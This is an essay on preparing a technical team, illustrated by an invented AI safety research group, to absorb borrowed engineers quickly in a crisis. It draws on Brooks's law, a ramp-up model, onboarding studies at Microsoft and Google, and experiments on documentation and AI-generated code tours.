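# Preparing a technical team to absorb new people quickly in a crisis: documentation, tooling, playbooks and AI assistants

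## What is absorptive capacity, and why does it matter in a crisis?

Absorptive capacity here means the number of newcomers a team can make useful within a given time. It matters most in a crisis, when for weeks or months there is more urgent work than the existing staff can do. Suppose a team of eight AI safety researchers tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour and looks for ways to prevent it. A model close to release starts to behave in a way nobody can explain, and the team's employer lends it ten capable engineers for eight weeks. In theory, the engineers can supply 80 person-weeks of work, more than the 64 the researchers can supply themselves. But the engineers do not know the team's code, have no accounts on its computing cluster, and cannot tell which of last month's results the team still trusts. Only the eight researchers can help them, and they already have too much to do.

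The case is invented, but some writers on AI safety expect a period like it, which they call crunch time, and ask what researchers should do before it comes. How much of the 80 weeks the team actually gets depends on how fast the engineers learn and how much of the researchers' time teaching them takes.

### Brooks's law

Software managers have argued about this problem for half a century under the name of Brooks's law. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks (1975) drew on his years managing IBM's OS/360, an operating system that occupied over 1,000 people at its peak, came out late and cost several times the estimate. He stated the law as "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later", which he admitted was an outrageous simplification. One reason is that every newcomer has to learn the technology, the project's aims and the plan of work, and an experienced colleague has to put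 other work aside to teach them. Each newcomer has to learn all of this, so the training burden grows in proportion to the number who join.

Communication grows faster than that. If everyone in a team of n people must coordinate with everyone else, the team has n(n-1)/2 links to maintain. Adding ten engineers to a team of eight researchers slightly more than doubles its size but raises the number of links from 28 to 153. Some work also can't be divided, because each step depends on the one before. Brooks gave debugging as an example and compared it to pregnancy, which takes nine months however many women a manager assigns. In safety research, someone tracing the cause of a strange behaviour often needs one experiment's result before designing the next, whereas running the same test on twenty models is easy to divide among people.

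Brooks worked through an example. Three people have four months to do a job of twelve man-months, but the first quarter of it takes them two months instead of one. Nine man-months remain. The manager adds two people, and one of the original three spends a month training them. The other two keep working during that month, which leaves seven man-months for a team of five. If training were the only loss, the five would finish in about six more weeks, two or three weeks sooner than the original three could have. Brooks nevertheless concluded that the job ends just as late as if nobody had joined, because the manager must also divide the work again, some finished work is lost, and testing takes longer. These further losses would have to total about three man-months for his conclusion to hold, but he did not estimate them.

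The best-known objection comes from McConnell (1999), in *Brooks' Law Repealed?*, who thought even the estimate of time lost to training was far too high. He doubted that three people could do so much in two months that a newcomer would need a whole month to catch up. He also questioned the baseline for calling a project late, since most schedules are too short from the start. He accepted that every project reaches a point after which new staff do harm, but he placed that point near the end and argued that managers who track progress badly believe they have reached it months too soon. McConnell had no measurements of training losses either, so his estimate is no better founded than the one he attacked. He added that projects with good documentation and good design are easier to split up and need less training, so they can take people on later with less risk.

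A simulation supports a more qualified answer than either man gave. Abdel-Hamid and Madnick (1988), in *On the portability of quantitative software estimation models*, built it from published findings and 27 interviews with project managers at five organisations. In the simulation, experienced staff produce less while they train newcomers. One example project took 430 days and 3,795 man-days of work when managers grew reluctant to hire well before the end, and 373 days and 4,322 man-days when they kept adding people until much later. The late additions raised the project's cost by 14% but shortened it by 13%. This result depends on the simulation's assumptions about how fast newcomers learn.

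Data from real projects mostly concern team size. Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022), in *Big Data = Big Insights?*, examined 201 open-source projects with more than 100,000 developers in total and found that output per person falls strongly as teams grow. Changes in who works with whom on the same code could explain the fall. Earlier studies of similar data had found the opposite, which Gote and colleagues attributed to poorly chosen projects and measures. Hoess, Paradis and colleagues (2025), in *Oops!...I did it again*, repeated the analysis with four different data-mining tools and found each time that output per person was lower in larger teams. However, a team's total output can still rise while output per person falls. Gote and colleagues also counted team members over 42-week windows, so a manager can learn little from their results about the first eight weeks after a sudden intake.

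### The older meaning of the term

The term "absorptive capacity" comes from management research, where it refers to absorbing information rather than new people. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, defined it as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new information from outside, assimilate it and apply it to commercial ends. They argued that this ability depends largely on prior related knowledge, as it does in individuals. In one experiment they cited, students who already knew Pascal learned another programming language, LISP, much more effectively than students who were new to programming. They also argued that a firm that has built some absorptive capacity in one period can build more, at less cost, in the next, while a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never catch up.

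Here, the team takes in people instead of information, and the newcomers do most of the learning because they have to take in what the team already knows. Prior knowledge still matters. Engineers who have worked on similar code will be useful sooner, so the choice of whom to borrow matters as well as what the team has prepared. The point about accumulation also still applies. Cohen and Levinthal held that part of a firm's capacity is specific to that firm, so the firm cannot buy it and quickly put it to use, and they cited earlier research that had found considerable delays before new technical staff fitted in. Much of the knowledge is tacit, meaning that experts know how to do things they have not written down and sometimes cannot. If newcomers acquire it only by working alongside experts, as Cohen and Levinthal believed, written preparation cannot fully replace that experience. Their statistical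 tests dealt with companies' spending on research and development, so applying the argument to a team of eight is reasoning by analogy.

A team might prepare in five ways before a crisis. It can write documentation, including code tours, which lead a reader through the code with an explanation at each stop. It can standardise its tools for running experiments, so that a newcomer can start one without asking an existing member. It can write an onboarding playbook, which is a plan for a newcomer's first days or weeks. It can keep a task queue, which lists separate pieces of work that a newcomer could take on. And it can set up an AI assistant that answers questions about the team's code. All of these take staff time in quiet months, and the crisis that would justify the effort may never come.

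### A model of ramp-up

The software-engineering blog post *How to avoid being a victim of Brooks' law* (Shape of Code, 2014) has the simplest version of the calculation. It assumes that a newcomer produces nothing during training, takes up some of the team's effort, and then works at a steady rate. Adding that person helps only if the time left after training exceeds the training effort divided by the newcomer's rate of output. If training takes ten days of the team's work and the newcomer then does half a day's work per day, they must stay more than twenty days after training to make up for it. The post adds that output actually rises gradually, perhaps starting during training, and that its author had no idea how long this takes.

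A gradual climb is easy to put in. Let R be the ramp-up time, the number of weeks from a newcomer's first day until they work at about the rate of established colleagues, and let T be the length of the crisis in weeks. If output rises in a straight line, a newcomer in week t of the climb works at t/R of the full rate. The total by the end of the crisis is the area under that line:

- T²/(2R) weeks of work, if the crisis ends before the climb does (T below R);
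- T - R/2 weeks of work, if the crisis lasts longer.

In a long crisis, a newcomer produces as much as someone who does nothing for half the ramp-up time and works at the full rate after that. The team must subtract from either figure the work its mentors would otherwise have done. This lost work equals the mentor time per newcomer multiplied by the mentor's productivity relative to a fully trained newcomer. That ratio is often above one, because the person who can best explain the code also tends to get the most done with it.

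In this example, which uses invented figures for the team of eight, the crisis lasts 8 weeks, ramp-up takes 12, and each newcomer needs one week of a mentor's time, which is worth two weeks of ordinary work. A newcomer therefore produces 64/24, or about 2.7, weeks of work and takes up 2 weeks of the team's. The table shows this case and three in which the team has prepared. All columns except the first two are in weeks of work.

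| Ramp-up time (weeks) | Mentor time per newcomer (weeks) | Newcomer's output | Cost of mentoring | Net gain per newcomer | Net gain from ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 2.7 | 2 | 0.7 | 7 |
| 12 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 1 | 1.7 | 17 |
| 6 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 30 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 40 |

The unprepared team gains about 7 weeks of work from the 80 weeks on loan. Halving the ramp-up time raises that to 30, and halving mentor time as well raises it to 40. These improvements are large because the starting figure is close to zero, and modest changes in the assumptions make that figure negative. In Brooks's example, one person trained two newcomers for a month, or about two mentor weeks each. With that much mentoring, each engineer on loan would set the team back 1.3 weeks. A teaching exercise, McGill University's *Forrester System Dynamics Modelling of Software Development Processes*, assumes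 that each newcomer takes up a quarter of an experienced person's time for 20 days, which equals the one week in the table. The ramp-up time is just as uncertain. Abdel-Hamid and Madnick used 80 working days, or 16 weeks, as an illustrative figure for how long a new team member needs to become fully productive. With a 16-week ramp-up and one mentor week per newcomer, the team gains nothing.

The length of the crisis matters more than any of this. With a 12-week ramp-up and 2 weeks of work lost to mentoring, a newcomer breaks even after 6.9 weeks, so the same engineers would be a net loss if they arrived two weeks into the crisis. With a 6-week ramp-up, they would break even after 4.9 weeks. A team seldom knows in advance how long it has. In his complaint about bad tracking, McConnell described projects that slipped by three weeks, took on nobody because three weeks was too short, and then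 kept slipping for six months. Over 26 weeks, even the unprepared team would gain 18 weeks of work from each newcomer.

### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out errors. *A fourth explanation to Brooks' Law* (2019) notes, in summarizing the usual explanations, that people who are still learning may introduce bugs, which make more work for everyone else. A newcomer's net output could therefore be negative at first. In safety research, the damage may be worse than lost time, since a faulty test can lead a team to believe that a dangerous AI model is harmless.

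People also learn at very different speeds. Suppose one engineer needs 4 weeks to ramp up and another needs 20. Their average is 12, as in the example, but in 8 weeks the first produces 6 weeks of work and the second 1.6. After subtracting 2 weeks of mentoring for each, the team gains 4 weeks of work from the first and loses 0.4 on the second. A team that could tell them apart early would do well to teach the first and send the second back, but the model doesn't include a way to identify them.

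Mentoring is also concentrated at the start. At McGill's rate, ten newcomers would occupy two and a half of the eight researchers for the first four weeks, when the crisis may be at its worst. Shape of Code suggests that a large intake could halt a project through many small delays, as colleagues wait for work from people who are busy teaching. A count of mentor hours, the time that established staff spend on newcomers, would not include those delays.

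Coordination is also missing, and nobody has a good formula for it. McGill University's exercise first has students reduce everyone's productivity by 0.6% times the square of the team's size. Under that rule, a team gets the most done with seven members and nothing done with thirteen, and a team of eighteen would undo finished work. The exercise calls the rule naive and recommends tables built from measurements. Productivity per person plausibly does fall as a team grows, at least when everyone works on one connected problem.

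People who work on separate problems face a different limit. Brooks observed that the number of people a project can use depends on how many independent subtasks it has. If the eight researchers can find only six independent pieces of work, the seventh engineer has nothing to do, however quickly that engineer learns.

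## Where does a newcomer's ramp-up time go?

The 12-week ramp-up in the example of the eight researchers was invented. Measured figures come from studies of permanent recruits at software companies rather than people on loan to research teams, but these studies also record what newcomers do in their first months and what slows them down. Preparation done in a quiet month helps later only if it removes one of those delays.

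### Eight product groups at Microsoft

The fullest study is *Ramp-up Journey of New Hires* (2015), by Rastogi, Thummalapenta and colleagues. They analysed check-ins, the changes that developers submit to a team's shared code, from eight Microsoft product groups, including Windows, Office and Azure. The study covered releases between 2009 and 2014, and new hires made up 14% to 49% of the developers in each group. They also sent a survey to 1,189 developers who had been at Microsoft for 6 to 13 months, so that respondents would have met the usual obstacles and still remember them, and 411 completed it.

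The study uses two milestones for new hires. The first is a check-in to the version of the code that the company ships, so test submissions don't count. The second is matching the median established colleague, which the study measures in three ways: check-ins, lines changed and files changed.

For confidentiality, the paper gives times only as percentages of the longest time anyone took. In every group, the median new hire made a first check-in within about 10% of that time. The groups differed much more in how long their slower hires took. In one group, a quarter of new hires needed more than 43% of the longest time, while in the quickest group a quarter needed more than 14%.

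New hires caught up on the number of check-ins first, then on lines changed, and last on files changed. Catching up on files changed took roughly twice as long as catching up on check-ins, presumably because changing many files requires a broader understanding of the code. A newcomer who submits small changes as often as anyone else can therefore look fully productive when they are only about halfway through ramp-up.

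Hires with more than a year of experience took about 20% longer to make a first check-in than those straight from university, and up to 22% longer to catch up on the number of files changed. Managers may have given them harder tasks, and a count of check-ins doesn't measure how hard the tasks were. Still, a team that borrows senior engineers shouldn't assume they will start faster.

### What an early first check-in is worth

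A fast first contribution did not mean that the rest of a newcomer's ramp-up would be short. Rastogi and colleagues correlated the time to first check-in with the further time each person needed after it. Across the eight groups and three measures, the coefficients range from +0.13 to -0.52, and most are slightly below zero.

An early first check-in can still shorten the overall ramp-up, because the second interval begins where the first ends. If one engineer makes a first check-in after one week and another after three, and both then need ten more weeks, the first engineer finishes two weeks earlier. So even with a correlation of zero, every day saved at the start could be a day saved overall. The negative coefficients suggest that newcomers lose some of that saving later, perhaps because the slow starters were meanwhile learning things that everyone has to learn at some point.

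*EngThrive* (Houck, Bozarth and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent and more encouraging evidence from Microsoft. An organisation of about 4,000 developers there deliberately gave new hires a trivial first pull request, a proposed change that colleagues review before it enters the shared code. The first pull request came 30% sooner, and these hires made 23% more pull requests over their first twelve months than a control group. In interviews, they said that the code itself hardly mattered, and that the task helped because it made them set up their computer, learn the tools and pick up the team's language.

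Both results can be true, since the earlier study compared people who started early or late for various reasons, while in this one managers deliberately changed the first task. I would still be careful with the 23%.

 

The paper omits the number of new hires in the experiment and how the organisation chose its control group. People who begin with small changes may also keep splitting their work into small pieces, which raises the number of changes without adding work. The choice of first task still matters, because engineering tasks such as fixing bugs make up most of onboarding, according to *A Case Study of Onboarding in Software Teams* (Ju, Sajnani and colleagues, 2021).

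### What newcomers blame

In the 2015 survey, 267 of the 405 people who answered a question on documentation thought that a lack of it had delayed their first check-in. Another 75 thought that it had sped it up, which seems implausible unless some of them misread the scale. In their comments, developers complained that documents were in different places and formats, and that some were out of date. Most groups also blamed the wait for access and permissions, code that depended on other people's work, and legacy code (old code the team still has to maintain). Several developers mentioned the time it took to set up their machines or find out which permissions they needed. They suggested attaching permissions to the team instead of to each person.

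Respondents in most groups said it helped to know the programming languages and tools already, to be familiar with processes such as code review, to have a mentor, and to ask questions without waiting to be invited, though answers from two groups differed. Some respondents added that the most useful teachers were colleagues who had only recently ramped up themselves. If that holds elsewhere, a team could take in two or three people first and have them help teach the rest, so that its experts spend less time teaching.

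New engineers at Google similarly named three main hindrances: having to learn a new technology, poor or missing documentation, and difficulty finding someone who knows the answer. *Developer Productivity for Humans, Part 5* (He, Shen and Zhang, 2023) describes the company's work on onboarding, and DX's newsletter issue *Developer Onboarding and Ramp-Up Time* summarises the findings.

At Microsoft, Rastogi and colleagues asked about preparatory tasks such as code reviews and practice assignments. In all seven groups that answered, the most common reply was that these tasks lengthened the time to first check-in. In most groups, respondents thought preparatory tasks and training programmes also lengthened the whole ramp-up. But in the open comments, developers praised boot camps and well-chosen starting tasks.

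Part of this is arithmetic, since a week of exercises delays the first real check-in by a week. Managers may also give more exercises to people who are already struggling. But experienced developers at other companies had similar complaints. In *Moving into a New Software Project Landscape*, Dagenais, Ossher and colleagues (2010) interviewed 18 newcomers to IBM projects, most of them experienced, and listed courses at the start among the obstacles. According to DX, experienced developers at Google preferred real tasks on their main project to sample tutorials and contrived starter projects, and would have benefited from skipping sessions on practices they already knew. Engineers on loan are likely to be experienced, so a general course in their first week could do harm. Holding the course before the crisis would avoid delaying urgent work.

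### How newcomers get stuck

Surveys depend on people noticing what slows them down, and observers have found that newcomers often don't. Begel and Simon (2008), in *Struggles of New College Graduates in their First Software Development Job*, watched eight recent graduates at Microsoft for a total of 85 hours. They grouped the graduates' difficulties under communication, collaboration, technical problems, cognition and orientation (finding one's way around a large body of code and an existing team). The graduates seldom struggled with programming itself. In a chapter of *Making Software* (2010), edited by Oram and Wilson, Begel and Simon add that the novices complained constantly in their own commentary about unfamiliar and undocumented tools but seldom told anyone else, so a team could lose days to a bad tool without hearing about it.

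The graduates also waited too long to ask for help. *Expect Less, Get More?* (Brooker, 2012), an engineer's blog post on the study, notes that all eight believed they had to do everything themselves to look good to their manager. Three of them had doctorates, so advanced training evidently doesn't prevent this belief. *The Struggles of New Graduates* (2008), a blogger's notes on a talk by Begel, reports that new developers were also bad at knowing when they were stuck.

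In one case in *Making Software*, a new developer, Vadim, could not reproduce a bug. A teammate read the bug report with him and saw that it was ambiguous, so Vadim was not at fault. The teammate helped him write to the report's author, then found that the author was in the building and suggested a visit. Vadim needed to learn that a bug report can be wrong and that it is normal to go and ask, and better documentation of the code would not have taught him that. Begel and Simon believed that intensive mentoring in the first month gives the best results, but in a crisis that is when experts have the least time to mentor.

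### Which delays a team can remove

Some delays shrink as people learn, but others persist. Ribeiro, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *Factors Impacting Developer Efficiency*, surveyed 27 developers at different companies twelve times between February and June 2026. The developers were taking a professional course and weren't necessarily new to their jobs. In the second survey, 16 of them reported that a lack of technical knowledge had slowed their work. Only 3 did in the ninth, but just 13 people answered that survey, and the number reporting this problem rose to 8 in the tenth. Reports of time lost searching for information followed a similar pattern. But 14 people reported waiting for other teams in the second survey, and 13 did in the eleventh. One developer spent a week on a one-day job because they needed access that a colleague controlled.

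Other knowledge takes years to build. Zhou and Mockus (2010) found in *Developer Fluency* that the number of tasks developers completed per month levelled off within a few months in small and medium projects, and within 12 months in a large one. But when they adjusted for task difficulty, output was still rising after three years. Developers also moved only gradually towards central tasks, those that matter most to customers, the whole system, the team or its future work. Nobody on loan for eight weeks will get that far, so existing staff have to keep the central work.

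The table lists the delays roughly from easiest to hardest to remove in advance. This order is a judgement, since none of these studies removed the delays one at a time.

| Delay | Evidence | What a team could do beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Access and permissions | Rastogi and colleagues; Ribeiro and colleagues | Approve access for a whole group before anyone arrives |
| Installing and configuring tools | Rastogi and colleagues; Dagenais and colleagues | Provide a working setup that newcomers can copy |
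| Missing, scattered or outdated documents | Rastogi and colleagues; DX | Write, collect and update them |
| Finding the person who knows | DX | Keep a list of who knows what |
| Unfamiliar technology | DX | Use common tools, or borrow people who know the team's own |
| Reluctance to ask for help | Begel and Simon | Schedule regular checks by a mentor, which still cost mentor hours |
| Waiting for other teams | Ribeiro and colleagues | Agree on faster approvals, if the other teams are willing |
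| Legacy code and dependencies | Rastogi and colleagues | Simplify the code, which is slow and expensive |
| Judgement about central tasks | Zhou and Mockus | Very little |

The first two delays matter more than their length suggests because they come at the start. Suppose the unprepared engineers in the earlier example spend the first of their 12 weeks waiting for accounts and installing software, and their output climbs steadily over the other 11. In an 8-week crisis, each produces 7²/(2 × 11), or about 2.2 weeks of work. Mentoring takes up 2 weeks of work per engineer, so ten of them gain the team about 2 weeks in total. If everything works on the first morning, each produces about 2.9 weeks of work, and the ten gain the team about 9 weeks after mentoring.

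A team can also choose people who have less to learn. Rastogi, Thummalapenta and colleagues (2017) found that former interns, and new hires located near the core development team, did better at first than other new hires. Their advantage shrank over time but did not disappear. In an eight-week crisis, the early advantage is what matters. Distance can also slow ramp-up. According to DX, Google's new hires took three to six weeks longer to ramp up when the pandemic forced the company to onboard them remotely.

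### What check-in counts miss

A count of check-ins leaves out the code new hires review, the tests they run, the bug reports they sort and the meetings they attend, as Rastogi and colleagues acknowledge. It also doesn't measure the quality of the changes. Google tried to do better by testing its measures against the self-ratings of more than 3,000 new developers on 17 engineering tasks. Two measures agreed with the ratings, normalised coding time per line and the normalised number of lines submitted. However, DX reports that both were so erratic for individuals that Google's researchers trusted them only for comparing training programmes across a whole cohort. A team that takes in ten people probably couldn't use them to tell whether its own preparation had worked.

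The Microsoft records also predate AI coding tools. Houck and colleagues expect the meaning of a pull request to change as developers write specifications and AI generates the code. A newcomer using AI may be able to submit a change on the first day without understanding much of the code it affects, so an early check-in would be weaker evidence of learning than it was in 2014. Permissions and slow approvals would still cause the same delays.

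Research work is even further from what these studies measured. There is some sign that companies can't expand it quickly. *Congestion in Onboarding Workers and Sticky R and D* (2023), an economics paper, offers crowded onboarding as an explanation for why it is costly to change research and development spending quickly. But the paper deals with firms and whole economies, so it can't show where one newcomer's time goes.

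The delays at the top of the table probably carry over to a safety team with little change, since an engineer without an account on the computing cluster can't run anything. Findings about the later part of the ramp-up are harder to apply. At IBM, Dagenais and colleagues found that newcomers could usually do their tasks without fully understanding the field their product served. Someone who joins a safety team can likewise run a standard test of a model without understanding the research behind it, but deciding whether to believe the result is harder. A broken product often fails a test or draws a complaint, whereas a faulty experiment can produce a plausible number that a newcomer doesn't know enough to question. A researcher may also spend a week finding that fault and check in only one line of code.

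## How much does written documentation help?

A researcher who spends a week finding a fault can save the next person that week by writing a paragraph about it, provided the next person finds the paragraph and believes it. Developers in the Microsoft survey by Rastogi and colleagues wanted more documentation of this kind, but few researchers have measured what happens when people get it. The gains they found are mostly modest and depend heavily on the task.

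### Which document answers which question

The eight researchers in the earlier example could write five kinds of document. Each answers a question that a newcomer would otherwise ask one of the researchers.

| Document | Question it answers | What makes it go out of date |
|---|---|---|
| System overview | What are the main parts, and where should I start reading? | Any reorganisation of the code |
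| Setup guide | How do I get this running? | New versions of tools and libraries |
| Record of design decisions | Why does it work this way and not the obvious way? | Very little, if each entry has a date |
| Log of failed experiments | Has anyone tried this, and what went wrong? | Very little, though a new model may make an old idea worth another try |
| Glossary | What does this team mean by this word? | New terms and shifts in meaning |

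The glossary can prevent damaging misunderstandings, though it looks like the least important of these. Suppose the team uses "baseline" for a model before its safety training, and a borrowed engineer takes it to mean the last released model. The engineer will then run the wrong comparison and get a result that looks fine.

Newcomers can find some answers in the code. *How Do API Documentation and Static Typing Affect API Usability?* (Endrikat, Hanenberg and colleagues, 2014) describes an observational study of 28 programmers at seven companies. They trusted source code more than documents because the documents might not match the code, but they found it exhausting to work out the reasons behind code when nobody had written them down. A team with little time should therefore probably document its reasons and its failures first. AI tools strengthen the case for this, since a model can explain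 what a function does within seconds but can't recover a reason that nobody recorded.

More documentation is not always better. Endrikat and colleagues cite an analysis that found little value in 40% to 50% of the content of the reference documentation for two large software libraries. They also cite surveys and interviews in which developers learning a library preferred a continuous explanation of how its parts work together on a task over separate, linked pages about each part. For a newcomer with eight weeks, a few pages that follow one experiment from start to finish may be more useful than a complete manual.

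### Experiments with and without documents

Eirik Tryggeseth of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology published one of the few direct tests in 1997. HCi, a company that sells documentation services, describes how it worked. More than 30 people had to work out how to change an uncommented C++ program of 2,700 lines. All received the code, a sample of its input and output, a presentation and a demonstration. Half also received the requirements specification, design documents, a test report and the user manual. The other half took 21.5% longer to understand the code, scored lower on a test of understanding and designed worse changes.

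The documents therefore saved about 18% of the time. If they shortened the whole ramp-up by the same proportion, the 12 weeks in the earlier example would fall to just under 10. Each borrowed engineer would then produce about 3.2 weeks of work in an eight-week crisis instead of 2.7. With 2 weeks lost to mentoring each engineer, the net gain from ten engineers would rise from about 7 weeks of work to about 12.

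That is a generous use of the result. Tryggeseth's participants described their changes in pseudocode, an outline of a program that doesn't have to run, so they avoided the problems with tools and permissions that take up much of a real newcomer's time. Endrikat and colleagues also complain that the experiment's design was not fully documented. HCi has a stake in the result, but Endrikat and colleagues also put the gain at about 20%.

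According to HCi, good programmers did better work than poor ones when they had the documents, but both did equally badly without them. HCi concludes that hiring the best people is a waste without documentation, which is a strong conclusion to draw from about thirty participants. If the pattern holds, though, a team that borrows strong engineers has more to gain from documents than one that borrows weak ones.

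Arisholm, Briand and colleagues (2005), in *The Impact of UML Documentation on Software Maintenance*, tested a narrower kind of document, the UML diagram. UML, the Unified Modeling Language, is a standard notation for drawing a program's parts and the messages that pass between them. In two experiments, 20 students in Oslo and about 78 in Ottawa had to change small programs for a cash machine and a drinks machine. Everyone received commented code and a short description of the system, which the researchers considered usual in practice, so the experiments tested what diagrams added to that. In Oslo, nine students had diagrams for every task and eleven had none, while in Ottawa each student worked with diagrams on one program and without them on the other.

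The table gives the medians from Ottawa, with the tasks in order of increasing difficulty.

| Task | Minutes without diagrams | Minutes with diagrams | Minutes with diagrams, including updating them | Tests passed without diagrams | Tests passed with diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Print an account statement | 66.5 | 82 | 128 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Transfer money between accounts | 75 | 87 | 149.5 | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
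| Check that the machine has the ingredients | 89.5 | 99 | 141 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Let customers design their own drink | 166.5 | 141 | 168 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

On the three easier tasks, the diagrams brought no clear benefit, and keeping them current made the work take far longer. On the hardest task, the median student passed five tests with the diagrams and none without them, but updating the diagrams used up the time they had saved. The result was similar on the hardest task in Oslo, which eight of the nine students with diagrams solved, compared with five of the eleven without.

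The diagrams helped the Oslo students with their hardest task, the ingredients check, but didn't help the Ottawa students with the same task. Arisholm and colleagues suggest that diagrams help when a task is difficult and people have already practiced using them. The Oslo students had practiced by the time they reached the ingredients check, but a newcomer in the first week has not.

Many students also ignored the diagrams. Only two of the nine in Oslo used them to find where to change the code, and four did not use them at all until they had finished the change. They said that they were more used to reading code, that studying the diagrams took too long, or that the tasks were small. For some of the Ottawa analyses, the researchers left out 11 students who never returned updated diagrams. Among the rest, the diagrams saved about 25 minutes on the hardest task, not counting the time spent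 updating them, and none of the solutions made with diagrams contained an incorrect change to the design, compared with about 41% of those made without. The exclusions may make the diagrams look more helpful than they were, because the researchers couldn't remove equally careless students from the other group, although they checked that average grades remained similar.

These programs had only about 300 to 350 lines each. Arisholm and colleagues expect the diagrams to help more with larger systems, since they helped only with complex work. That is plausible, but the experiments did not test it. For a safety team, the gain in correctness may matter more than the lack of time savings, because a change in the wrong place could invalidate an experiment.

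### The panel study at Google

*What Improves Developer Productivity at Google?* (Cheng, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2022) found no detectable effect of documentation on productivity. The study used two surveys, nine months apart, of 2,139 engineers who rated their own productivity on a five-point scale. It analysed 39 possible influences, including how often the company's internal documentation met an engineer's needs and how much poor documentation got in the way. Yet Google's engineers, both new and established, often name poor documentation as one of their main hindrances.

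This design compares each engineer with the same engineer nine months earlier, so differences that stay constant, such as education, can't explain the result, and neither can anything that affects the whole company equally. That makes it stronger evidence than a single survey, which might show only that productive people work on well-documented projects. But the design can't rule out influences that change for one person and not another. If an engineer gains a mentor between the surveys, the analysis may attribute the improvement to something else. For most of the factors, it also can't show whether the factor or the change in productivity came first.

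The null result is probably not due to chance. The estimates for documentation are close to zero, and the published p-values imply that an effect even half as large as that of code quality would be surprising among these engineers. But the survey went only to people who had worked for the company for at least six months, and most of them had presumably already learned what the setup guide and overview could teach them. Engineers also rated only their own productivity. If a good page saves a newcomer from interrupting a colleague, the newcomer's rating would not include the colleague's share of the benefit. In a result closer to the newcomer's situation, engineers who felt more hindered by having to learn a new platform or technology rated their productivity lower.

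Satisfaction with the quality of a project's code had a much clearer effect. Moving from very dissatisfied to very satisfied was associated with a 10.5% rise in self-rated productivity. In a further analysis of 3,389 engineers, Cheng and colleagues found that improvements in this rating came before faster work, but not the other way round. A team might therefore help newcomers more by cleaning up a confusing piece of code than by writing a page to explain it. Cheng and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people found errors 14% faster when the code used descriptive names.

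Code and documents can also support each other. In an experiment by Endrikat and colleagues, developers had to use an unfamiliar library of about 2,000 lines. Some worked with code that declared what kind of data each variable holds, and others worked without these declarations. Written documentation saved more time for those who had the declarations. Much AI research code is in Python, where such declarations are optional, so a team could add them to the parts that newcomers will use most.

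### Code tours

A code tour puts the explanation next to the code, so that the learner doesn't have to match a document to a file. Google has used "codewalks" of this kind to train new engineers. The drawback is the time it takes an expert to choose the stops and explain each one. Kara, İsmail and colleagues (2026), in *LACY*, describe a system that gives part of this work to a language model. They developed it with Beko, a home-appliance manufacturer with about 50,000 employees. A tour takes shape in five steps:

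1. The expert selects the files and lines to cover and states, in writing or aloud, what the tour is for.
2. The model drafts the stops, an explanation for each, and a set of quiz questions.
3. The expert corrects the draft and adds what the model couldn't know, such as the reasons for a design or the cases that cause trouble.
4. The learner follows the stops inside the code editor, which highlights the relevant lines. If something is unclear, the learner can attach a question to that stop for the expert to answer later.
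5. The learner takes the quiz. Each question links to a stop, so the learner can go back to the code after a wrong answer, and the expert can see which explanations failed.

Learners can also ask the model for a tour without an expert's help. Kara and colleagues compared such tours with experts' tours on Bankhet, a program of more than 30,000 lines that has sent Beko's payments to banks since 2007. Only two engineers knew it well, and both had become managers. The five learners were new hires or developers from other projects who might have to maintain it. Each spent about an hour on one feature with an expert's tour and podcast, and another hour on a different feature with tours they generated themselves. The researchers varied which kind of tour came first and which feature it covered.

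Learners averaged 83% on the ten-question quizzes after the expert-guided tours and 57% after the AI-only tours, a difference of two to three questions. However, the expert who made the guided tours also prepared the quizzes alongside them, so the questions probably suited what those tours covered. The second expert wrote a separate marking scheme and rated the learners' spoken explanations without knowing which kind of tour each had followed. These ratings were 79% for the guided tours and 76.8% for the AI-only ones. This comparison is fairer and shows almost no difference, though five learners are too few to rule one out.

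The study also can't show whether either kind of tour is better than a written overview, because Bankhet had no ordinary documentation for Kara and colleagues to compare the tours with. The learners rated the tours about as highly as a live walkthrough with an expert, but nobody tested what they learned from a walkthrough.

The experts said they found no inaccuracies to correct in the model's drafts. They mostly adjusted the level of detail, and one added context about the business. Adding that context may be the best use of an expert's time. Beko's IT director estimated that only a fifth of the code handles the critical business logic, and said that "AI cannot tell you which 20%".

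Kara and colleagues say that the system reduced the burden on experts, but they did not count mentor hours before and after. Senior developers at Beko estimated that they normally spent 10 to 20 hours on each new hire, and the two Bankhet experts estimated 20 to 40. All five learners expected to ask fewer questions after the tours, but a prediction made at the end of a session is weak evidence of what they would do over the following weeks.

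The time needed to make a tour is clearer. An expert took about 30 minutes, compared with 20 for a typical live walkthrough, so a tour saves time from the second learner onward if the expert would otherwise teach them one at a time. For ten engineers, it would save almost three hours. But if all ten arrive at once, the expert can show them the code together in 20 minutes, which is less than the tour takes to make. The advantage of a tour in a sudden intake is that the expert can make it months earlier. Twenty tours would take about ten hours in a quiet period, a quarter of the mentor week that the earlier example assumed for a single newcomer.

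### Documents go stale

Documentation prepared far ahead of a crisis can go out of date as the code changes. Developers at Beko said that often only the code gets updated. A wrong page can be worse than a missing one, because the reader spends time following it before starting to doubt it. *Usage and usefulness of technical software documentation* (2014), a case study of one company, lists accuracy among the qualities that matter most to a document's usefulness.

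Leotta, Ricca and colleagues (2013), in *A Pilot Experiment to Quantify the Effect of Documentation Accuracy*, tried to measure the harm done by outdated documentation. They gave 21 students two Java programs of 14,000 and 17,000 lines, one with recent diagrams and the other with older ones. With the recent diagrams, the students completed about 15% more correct tasks per minute. The overall difference was statistically significant, but of the four individual tasks, only the last showed a significant difference, and on two of the others the students did slightly worse on average with the recent diagrams. Even the recent diagrams were far from accurate, scoring 0.41 and 0.57 on an index where 1 means that everything in the diagrams matches the code. The older ones scored 0.32 and 0.44. Since no group worked without diagrams, the experiment can't show at what point outdated documentation becomes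 worse than none.

The first defence against outdated documentation is to check it automatically where possible. A team can write its setup guide as a series of commands and have a clean machine run them every night. When a new library version breaks the installation, the team finds out the next morning instead of on the day ten engineers arrive. The same approach works for code examples. A simple script can also flag every tour stop whose lines have changed, but it can't check whether an explanation is still true.

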